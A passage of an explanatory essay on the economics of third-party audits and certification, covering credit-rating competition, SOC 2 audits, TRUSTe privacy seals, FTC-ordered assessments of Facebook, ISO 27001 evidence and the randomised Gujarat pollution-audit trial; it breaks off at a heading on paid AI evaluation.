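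Credit ratings are a closer match in one respect, because an issuer gains nothing from a good rating unless investors believe it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market for decades. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor, faster in some industries than in others. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used those differences to test how Fitch's growth affected the two older agencies' ratings from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s.

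Where Fitch gained more market share, the older agencies' ratings rose, though only by a fraction of a step on the rating scale. The ratings also corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded and became worse at predicting which companies would default. The worse default predictions are particularly important because higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer.

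*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) casts doubt on this result. It found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. The emissions study is therefore stronger evidence that competition causes leniency, but it comes from a market where the paying customer doesn't benefit from strict checks.

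The inequality from the first section suggests that competition could make cutting corners harder to deter. In the example there, cutting corners gained the auditor 12,000 and put 500,000 at risk, so the chance of detection had to exceed 2.4 per cent to deter it. If competition halves all fees, the client is worth 10,000 instead of 20,000 and the auditor has only 250,000 to lose. Skipping the work still saves 6,000, because the staff hours cost the same, so the chance of detection must now exceed 3.6 per cent. If more rivals also make an unhappy client more likely to leave, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5, the threshold rises to 4.4 per cent.

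### Can a cheap audit be a good one?

A low price can also reflect real savings. Suppose a SOC 2 audit used to take 80 hours, with 50 spent chasing and sorting evidence and 30 on testing and judgement. If software cuts the 50 hours to five, the audit takes 35 hours and could cost less than half as much, with the same time spent on testing and judgement.

Software can even improve the testing. An auditor who checks 25 of Wrenpay's 2,000 software changes by hand may miss a rare problem, but a program connected to the company's live system could check them all. Journal of Accountancy acknowledges that these tools let auditors take evidence directly from clients' systems. Vendors argue that they have made SOC 2 more accessible, which matters to a start-up that can't sell to large customers without a report.

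Many of the loudest critics also compete with the cheap firms. The accountants quoted in the February article worked for established audit firms, which would gain if buyers came to distrust low prices. Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* argues that software platforms should not choose the auditor, and advertises Boulay's own independence. RISCPoint's press release *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (August 2026) compares the whole market to the run-up to Andersen's collapse, and RISCPoint also has an interest in the outcome. These interests don't make the critics wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to checks that anyone can repeat, such as comparing an auditor's reports side by side.

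Reducing competition would also cause problems, as French companies waiting for the Lexing certificate have found. A sole auditor could charge high fees and keep clients waiting, and clients would have nowhere else to go if it did poor work.

### When does competition improve quality?

Competition improves checking when buyers can observe quality and care about it, as in insurance ratings. A.M. Best was the only agency that rated American insurers until Standard & Poor's entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market*, found that an insurer had to be safer to earn a given grade from Standard & Poor's than to earn the equivalent grade from A.M. Best.

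Insurers still chose the stricter test because, unlike New York drivers choosing a garage, they had a reason to. A.M. Best gave insurers of varying strength the same grade, so the stronger ones in each grade tended to buy a second rating to set themselves apart. This only made sense if the people reading the ratings knew that the second agency was stricter.

SOC 2 buyers fall somewhere between the two. DeepDelver recounts that quite a few large customers never opened the report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the penetration test results and the latest risk assessment. The author's company could not honestly provide these, so it lost several deals.

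Even a diligent customer can't tell from a single report whether the auditor ran the tests, but a large customer may be able to compare many reports. A bank with hundreds of software suppliers may already hold dozens of SOC 2 reports from the same auditor, and can compare them as the AICPA now recommends that peer reviewers do. If the reports all list the same sample sizes and show that no supplier lost a customer, the bank can refuse that auditor's reports. A small business that receives one report a year can't make this comparison, so it would need the bank or the AICPA to name the auditor publicly.

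## Do certified companies protect data better?

Comparing an auditor's reports can reveal that nobody ran the tests, but customers care more about whether certified companies lose less data. Counting breaches at companies with and without certificates can make certification look more or less effective than it is, because companies usually decide for themselves whether to seek a certificate.

Suppose a country has 1,000 payroll companies. Half are careful and have a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, and half are careless and have a 6 per cent chance. Five hundred of them hold a certificate. In the first row of the table, the certificate has no effect on risk, but 400 of its holders are careful companies that found it easy to get. In the second row, the certificate halves every holder's risk, but 400 of its holders are careless companies whose worried customers demanded it.

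| Who holds the certificate | Real effect on risk | Breach rate with certificate | Breach rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly careful companies | None | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Mostly careless companies | Halves it | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Simply comparing certified companies with uncertified ones makes the useless certificate look excellent and the useful one look almost worthless. Although the first certificate doesn't make companies safer, it could still help a customer choose a supplier, because the companies that hold it are safer. A government would gain nothing by making it compulsory, because careless companies would then get it without becoming more careful.

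### Were websites with a privacy seal safer?

In the 2000s many American websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certifier that charged them up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether these sites treated visitors better than other sites did, using data on about 529,000 of the web's most popular sites.

The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and tested them automatically. The software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that address received. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs a site offered and scan them for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed SiteAdvisor's tests.

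| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Most TRUSTe sites passed, but they were more than twice as likely to fail as sites without the seal. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should reassure a visitor only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. But about 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones.

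The result held after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. Another possible explanation was that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which could fail an automated test in more ways, so Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker among these sites but still statistically significant.

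SiteAdvisor tested for somewhat different things than TRUSTe promised. For example, a site could send a new member hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman argues that the tests still covered what visitors cared about, because visitors took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It conceded that its own programme would err the other way. It also said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something before being certified.

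If that is true, TRUSTe may have improved its members even though they remained worse than average. Suppose 8 per cent of them would have been untrustworthy without its review, and the review cut this to 5.4 per cent. Certification would then have done some good, but the seal would still have been a bad sign to a visitor. Edelman's data can't rule this out, because he compared members with other sites and not with the same sites before they joined.

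### Why did bad sites want the seal?

A site that makes money by passing on email addresses needs visitors to trust it enough to enter theirs, so a seal may be worth more to it than to a well-known shop that people already trust. A thorough review would deter such a site, because it would have to fail or give up the practice that made it money. But TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, so a bad site could get the seal about as easily as a good one.

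One of Edelman's examples is Maxmoolah.com, which promised "free" gifts to people who completed a series of offers. In a test, an email address given to the site received 485 messages a week. TRUSTe replied that Maxmoolah had left the programme, and that another of the four sites Edelman named had appeared on its member list only because of a database error. Carolyn Hodge, replying for TRUSTe under the same post, acknowledged that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had identified them.

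If visitors learned that a seal like this was unreliable, they would stop trusting it, and sites would then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that visitors learn slowly, so later members benefit from the good reputation of early ones. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 members, none of which SiteAdvisor's later tests marked as untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4 per cent were untrustworthy. This is lower than 5.4 per cent, probably because it includes members outside the most popular sites. The trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison, since Edelman had to judge sites' past behaviour by their current behaviour, and some bad sites from 1998 may have closed before anyone could test them.

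TRUSTe had little financial reason to be stricter. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers get paid for each certificate they issue and get nothing for rejecting an applicant. But BBBOnline, a rival programme from the Better Business Bureau, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year. Charging the certified sites therefore can't by itself explain why the two programmes' members were so different.

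BBBOnline's entry rules are a more likely explanation. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and go through a detailed evaluation. However, the numbers are small. If BBBOnline's members were no better than other sites, about seven of the 287 would have failed, and there would be three or fewer failures by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Edelman's regressions also show no statistically significant advantage.

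BBBOnline's careful evaluation was also slow. The programme had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed to new applicants. The bureau's separate reliability seal had some 50,000 members, who received less scrutiny, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy members. Nigeria and Luxembourg later faced a similar choice between certifying many organisations and examining a few properly.

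### The reviews that TRUSTe didn't do

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

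Without admitting wrongdoing, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The FTC made the order final in March 2015. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said that the missed reviews involved clients on multi-year contracts, and that the company had checked "the vast majority" of them every other year (Bailey, 2014, *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*).

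The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, probably less than a careful review would have cost in staff time. Bad publicity may have cost TRUSTe more. TRUSTe also seems to have failed to look for problems, rather than found them and kept quiet to please a client. Clients on multi-year contracts could not easily leave, so TRUSTe had less to fear from reviewing them honestly, but skipping the reviews still saved it money.

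In April 2017 TRUSTe agreed to pay $100,000 to settle a related case in New York. According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement with the New York Attorney* (2017), the state's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had not properly checked whether customers' websites for children ran third-party tracking software. TRUSTe allegedly failed to scan most or all of the children's pages on 32 customers' websites.

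Neither case shows how many of the unchecked companies mistreated people's data, and many may have behaved well. But their visitors relied on a yearly review that, according to the FTC, often didn't happen.

### Facebook's clean report

Independent reviews of Facebook's privacy programme missed problems that led to the largest privacy penalty ever imposed. In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle FTC charges that it had deceived users about who could see their information. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years.

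Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but its leaders and veterans recognised potential conflicts of interest, according to the Daily Herald. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the paper that the country had been "trying to do it on the cheap".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | A quiz app collects data on its users and their Facebook friends, as Facebook's rules then allow |
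| February 2015 | The two-year period covered by PwC's report begins |
| Late 2015 | Facebook learns that the app's developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm |
| February 2017 | The period covered by PwC's report ends |
| March 2018 | The FTC announces that it has reopened its investigation of Facebook |
| July 2019 | The FTC announces a $5 billion penalty |

PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated "with sufficient effectiveness" throughout the two years. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) points out that the app had collected its data before the period began. PwC could therefore have overlooked the collection without doing poor work. But Facebook discovered the sale during the period, and *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that the heavily redacted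 document didn't make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about it. Either PwC was working without the most important fact of the period, or it knew about the sale and must have decided that it didn't change its opinion.

The FTC's later case is a stronger reason to doubt that opinion. In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had kept sharing information about users' friends with outside apps until at least June 2018, without many users' knowledge. It also alleged that Facebook generally gave developers access to large amounts of data without first screening them or their apps. If the FTC was right, these weaknesses existed throughout the two years that PwC assessed.

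The FTC had noticed some gaps in PwC's work before the affair. EPIC (2018), a privacy group, sued for the agency's emails and found that staff had complained that the 2015 report did not show "whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions" on its privacy programme. They raised similar concerns about the 2017 report. Facebook had bought WhatsApp by then, so the omission was serious.

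### How does an assessment differ from an audit?

Journalists and FTC officials often called these reviews audits. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, argues that they were much weaker than the word suggests. The World Privacy Forum had also complained that FTC staff confused assessments with audits.

IAPP distinguishes audits from assessments by who sets the standard. An auditor measures a company against criteria that already exist, while an assessor certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. The distinction is less clear in accounting, where an attestation also counts as a kind of audit. Gray mainly objects to the kind of attestation that Google and Facebook chose, in which management wrote the claims and selected the criteria, and the assessor looked for evidence to support the claims.

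A security expert quoted by Gray compares a company seeking certification to an athlete who designs a high-jump bar, decides how high to set it and then jumps over it. The certifier confirms only that the company met the standard it set for itself.

PwC also assessed Google, on seven points that included whether it had a written privacy programme, staff working on it and a process for assessing risks. A company could satisfy all seven and still use people's data in ways they never agreed to. In Gray's example from security, an assessor checks that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to create an account with a weak one.

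Relying on management's claims is especially risky in privacy cases. Gray observes that the FTC's cases usually arise from problems that a company overlooked or did not properly disclose, rather than from deliberate wrongdoing. Managers can't tell an assessor about a problem they haven't noticed. An assessor might have found such problems independently by tracing where personal data went inside and outside the company, but the reports Gray read did not appear to include this tracing.

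Gray had only the redacted reports, so PwC may have done some of the missing tests and described them in passages the public can't see. For instance, the published version of Google's first report does not mention the FTC's case over Google's tracking of Safari users, although the report and the case covered the same period.

Gray does not think the FTC had to abandon attestations. A detailed enough attestation would "look very much like an audit", and the agency could have sent back inadequate reports. It was stricter in 2017 with Upromise, which it accused of submitting assessments that were too narrow. The resulting order required Upromise to get the FTC's advance approval for the next assessment's assessor, scope and design.

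### What did a stricter assessment of Facebook find?

Facebook's new order, which took effect in 2020, changed the assessor's instructions. The assessor now had to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and could not rely mainly on management's claims. The order also forbade Facebook to mislead the assessor and allowed the FTC to approve or remove the assessor.

Facebook selected the consulting firm Protiviti, and FTC staff and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's first report covered the six months to April 2021. Facebook and the FTC later described the report very differently.

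Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the key foundations of an effective programme were in place "even if some are still developing". Protti described the assessment's recommendations as what one would expect for a complex programme at an early stage.

The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* quotes the same passage about foundations, but also Protiviti's conclusion that "substantial additional work" was necessary. Its discussion of the individual gaps covers more than 1,000 numbered paragraphs of findings, though much of the text is redacted. FTC staff considered the gaps a substantial risk to the public. Protiviti's summary alone gave little indication of this.

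Facebook chose Protiviti, yet Protiviti reported many problems. This suggests that strict instructions and an attentive regulator can improve an assessment even when the audited company picks the assessor. But too much changed at once to be sure. A different firm did the work, and the new order required more of Facebook, so there were more ways to fall short. Facebook had also just paid $5 billion, and may have wanted an honest list of its weaknesses more than it had in 2017.

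### Do ISO 27001 certificates go with fewer breaches?

ISO 27001 has existed long enough for researchers to test whether certified companies protect data better, but much of the research measures something other than breaches. Several studies use share prices. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found a statistically significant rise in share prices beyond what market movements would explain.

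*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found the opposite for ISO 27001. Share prices fell after 76 certifications, but rose after 145 events involving Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate for basic security measures. The two studies cover different companies, which may explain the disagreement. A higher share price might also mean only that investors expected the certificate to bring in customers.

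Mirtsch et al. surveyed 125 certified German companies about why they had adopted ISO 27001 and what effects they had noticed. The answers are useful for understanding motives and obstacles, but they can't show whether certified companies have fewer breaches, because the survey included no uncertified companies for comparison and managers who have paid for a certificate may be inclined to think well of it.

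A student thesis by Pandey analyses 40 major breaches and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas of ISO 27001 most relevant to preventing them. This may help a company decide which controls to work on first. But every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often certified companies avoid one.

Suppose ten of the 40 organisations had held a certificate. If a quarter of all similar organisations held one, certified organisations would be breached about as often as the rest. If half held one, the odds of a breach would be a third as high for certified organisations as for the rest. A researcher therefore also needs to know how common certificates are among similar organisations that were not breached.

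None of these studies estimates how much an ISO 27001 certificate reduces the risk of a breach, but that doesn't show that the certificate has no effect.

### What data would settle it?

A better study would match breach records to certificates. Regulators and insurers have many of the breach records, and certification bodies know who held a certificate, on which dates and for which systems. Researchers would need to know which systems were covered, because a breach of Wrenpay's uncertified expenses app would be little evidence about the audit of its payroll product. They could then compare certified companies with others of the same size and industry that hold similar data.

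If 2 per cent of uncertified companies have a breach each year and certification cuts this to 1.5 per cent, a study would need to follow about 11,000 companies in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A few notorious cases, such as the two Delve customers that suffered security incidents, therefore can't show whether certified companies protect data better.

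Following each company over time would help show whether getting a certificate improves data protection or whether companies that already protect data well are more likely to seek certification. Researchers could compare newly certified companies with similar companies that get their first certificate a few years later, since both groups chose to apply. This comparison can still mislead, because some companies seek a certificate right after a breach, when they would probably have improved anyway, and others hire a new head of security in the same year. Certified companies may also be better at noticing breaches, which would make their records look worse.

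A lottery would control for selection better. A government that wanted to help small companies could offer to pay for certification, draw the winners at random from the applicants, and compare all the winners with all the losers. A few hundred companies would have too few breaches to compare, so the government could hire testers to look for security flaws in both groups without telling them which companies had won. SiteAdvisor's software did something similar when it tested websites without regard to their seals.

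Regulators could learn something sooner by checking how often assessors had passed a practice that the regulator's own investigators later found unlawful. The FTC could do this with the assessments its orders require, and Nigeria's regulator could do it with its audit returns. The FTC may have to request some of the assessments first because, as Gray notes, some of its orders, including Facebook's, require companies to submit their two-yearly assessments only when the agency asks. The investigated companies would not be typical, so this would not give a breach rate for certified companies in general, but it would show which kinds of problems assessors tend to miss.

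## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The strongest causal evidence on this question comes from outside data protection. Researchers have run a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India. There are also studies of what happened when a credit rating agency changed who it charged, and of who pays for audits of factories that supply large companies.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

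Since 1996, a court order has required heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Until 2015, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year and measure what came out of the chimneys and drains. The written rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

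*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review, and industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator wasn't acting on them.

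The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, a lottery put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's pay came from a central pool instead of from the plant.
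- The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places for a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.

In the second year, the backchecks also affected pay. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

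Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges measured. The table gives the results for particulates, a harmful air pollutant.

| Share of particulate readings just below the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | Old system | New system |
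|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Measured in backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the backchecks showed that 59 per cent did. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors reported. This suggests that many auditors were writing down a number that would pass without attracting attention, which was cheaper than taking measurements.

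Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Better firms joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

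The plants also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a research network involved in the trial, reports a 28 per cent fall. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues found that the dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks by a third to a half if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

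The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time. It did so less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

### Which of the changes mattered?

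The experiment can't show how much difference the payer made, because the plants under the new system got all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work well alone. If the fee rises but nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If someone checks the work but plants still choose their auditors, an auditor can still win clients through a reputation for leniency. If the auditor is assigned but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to do the tests.

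Each change affected a term in the opening section's inequality, s + qR > pL, where s stands for the work saved, qR for keeping the client, and pL for the risk of getting caught.

| Change in Gujarat | Effect on the inequality |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | q falls, because the plant can't replace a strict auditor |
| Central pool | q falls, because the plant can't withhold the fee |
| Higher fixed fee | L rises, because the auditor has better-paid work to lose |
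| Backchecks | p rises, because false readings are more likely to come to light |
| Accuracy bonus | L rises, because inaccurate readings reduce the fee |

None of these changes reduced s, the cost of the skipped work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who began doing the work properly spent an extra 26,000 rupees on travel, sampling and laboratory tests, while pay rose by an average of 21,000. The top and bottom fees in the second year differed by only 17,500 rupees, so the bonus alone would not have covered that cost. Auditors probably also feared losing their assignments or their certification.

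Backchecks made that fear realistic. An auditor who skipped the work at ten plants, each with a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, had an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one. One odd reading might be bad luck, because pollution varies from day to day, but an auditor who invented readings everywhere would soon have a poor record.

Two further results give some idea of the parts' separate effects. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, although other things could have changed then too. And after a surprise backcheck at a plant that still chose and paid its own auditor, that auditor's other reports under the old system became more accurate. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that rechecking can help even when the auditee still pays.

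### What happened when bond issuers began to pay?

Bond ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. Investors use a rating to judge how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated some of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid Standard & Poor's.

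*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while investors paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After issuers began paying instead, Standard & Poor's ratings rose until they matched Moody's. They rose only for bonds on which Standard & Poor's could expect higher fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy.

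This pattern fits the inequality well. When investors paid, issuers had no fee to withdraw, so qR was close to zero. After 1974, qR was largest for issuers that would pay high fees, and weak issuers had the most reason to resent a low rating. Unlike the Gujarat reforms, the switch did not come with backchecks or random assignment of auditors, so these can't explain the higher ratings. But the timing of Standard & Poor's switch was not random, so something else that happened around 1974 may have raised its ratings of those bonds.

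A higher rating is also not necessarily less accurate. Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh when investors paid, and investors have their own reasons to want particular ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating lets them earn the high yield without holding the extra capital.

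The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) goes further in defending the present system and concludes that ratings paid for by issuers are less biased than the alternatives. It points out that even around the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years than those with lower ones. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too highly, which would matter to an investor relying on a top rating.

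Fazeli's result is a good reason not to assume that relying parties always want accuracy. A customer who needs a supplier approved quickly may want a lenient SOC 2 auditor as much as the supplier does.

### Do factory auditors find less when the factory pays?

Large companies often set rules on working conditions for the factories that supply them, and send private auditors to check. The company pays for some audits and the factory pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world.

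Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also found that audit teams reported fewer violations if they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or consisted only of men.

These are associations, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. A factory that pays for its own audit may be better run, and a factory on its second visit may have fixed the problems from the first. But the results on who pays match those from the bond market, which is a very different industry.

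Credit ratings also offer a parallel to the repeat visits. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. If the agencies had learned that these companies were safer, fewer of them should have defaulted. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings suggested.

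The inequality describes auditors who could do the job but are tempted not to. The result on training concerns auditors who lack the skill, and taking the choice of auditor away from clients would not make them more competent. An auditor who doesn't know how to recognise falsified time sheets will miss them no matter who pays, and a DPCO in Nigeria that qualified through data analytics may have similar difficulty assessing a company's security.

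### What happened to the Gujarat reforms?

The regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012, but the court that had ordered the audits did not approve the reforms until 2015. New software now assigns auditors across the state, so that neither officials nor auditors can influence who audits which plant. The plants can no longer choose their auditor or negotiate the fee, but J-PAL notes that they still pay it.

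The regulator had not introduced backchecks by 2019. 3ie, which supported the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this.

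Gujarat therefore reduced qR but did little to raise p. In the opening section's worked example, that change alone was not enough.

CAG's *Other important issues*, a later review by India's national audit office, examined audit reports on 26 industrial sites for 2017 to 2019. Only six reports calculated the site's total air pollution emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some of the auditors' readings did not match those from the regulator's inspections or the sites' automatic monitors. The regulator had not asked the auditors about the missing figures.

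These findings are discouraging but hard to compare with the trial. The sites included refineries and power stations, while the trial covered small and medium-sized plants. The regulator had not told auditors to calculate total emissions for some of the largest polluters, and the state government replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not totals. CAG also did not compare the audits with pre-2015 audits, which may have been worse.

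Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but had not adopted one by 2019, partly because neither had third-party auditors to reform. 3ie and J-PAL describe later experiments with other pollution policies, such as emissions trading, but neither reports a repeat of the audit trial.

Random assignment has since become national policy in India. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require a "random assignment method" for matching auditors with companies. But another rule lists audits that the company itself assigns, so it is unclear how widely the requirement applies. The rules also bar auditors from reviewing their own work.

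The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, but the rule listing its duties doesn't specify how many audits it must recheck. If it rechecks very few, India could repeat Gujarat's omission nationally.

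### Objections to assigning auditors and paying them centrally

It was surely predictable that the old system would do worse in the Gujarat trial, but the trial also measured how much false reporting there was. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) accepts that this evidence helped overcome resistance inside the regulator, but calls the old system a straw man and notes that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small building projects such as schools. However, the old system was an ordinary auditee-pays arrangement, with better safeguards on paper than many others have, including Nigeria's.

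A more serious objection is that a central payer may not care about quality. An official who pays auditors from a pool loses nothing personally if the work is poor. With a flat fee, a careless auditor earns a larger profit than a careful one. Random assignment can make this worse, because a good auditor can no longer win extra clients. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged more even under Gujarat's old system, so these changes could remove at least a small existing reward for accuracy.

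A central payer can restore that reward by paying for accuracy, as the trial did, or by giving accurate auditors more assignments. Both need backchecks, which cost money. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on reducing pollution, and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Even if the benefits are that large, they go mostly to people who breathe the air and use the water, so a regulator with a tight budget may still cut the backchecks first.

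Random assignment can also waste expertise. An auditor who has spent years on dye factories may be assigned to a cement works, and a new auditor has to learn how each client operates. Suppose an audit takes 100 hours, plus 40 hours of learning in the first year. If the auditor changes every year, each audit takes 140 hours, but with three-year assignments the average falls to about 113. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's business is expensive, as in financial auditing. A regulator can also hold a separate lottery for each specialty, as long as each has enough auditors for a meaningful draw.

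The evidence on repeat visits is a reason to keep those assignments fairly short, but it doesn't show where the limit should be. The best length probably depends on how complicated the client is.

A public payer may also have its own reasons to want lenient audits. Gujarat's government wanted to attract industry, and in February 2018 it abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts. Whatever the reason, the cuts left fewer people to read audits or follow up with auditors, which can weaken an audit scheme even if nobody is bribed. The colleges that do the backchecks could also start colluding with auditors, a risk that Duflo and colleagues raise because their trial lasted only two years.

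Publishing the audits would help, because residents and rival experts could look for suspicious patterns such as readings just below the limit. Gujarat did not publish its reports, and the 2025 national rules treat unauthorised disclosure of confidential project information as misconduct. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency could make the new auditors less credible. An outside body can also check the regulator, as CAG did in Gujarat, though its findings came several years after the audits.

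The Gujarat approach will be harder to copy where auditors make judgements rather than measurements. Two competent people who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers. In data protection, a second auditor could repeat some tests of Wrenpay's controls, such as restoring a backup. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether Wrenpay's use of salary data is fair. If their pay depended on matching each other, both might give the most conventional answer. A regulator that wants to reward accuracy in data protection would do better to base the bonus on tests that someone else can repeat.

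## Who evaluates AI systems for pay, and on what terms?

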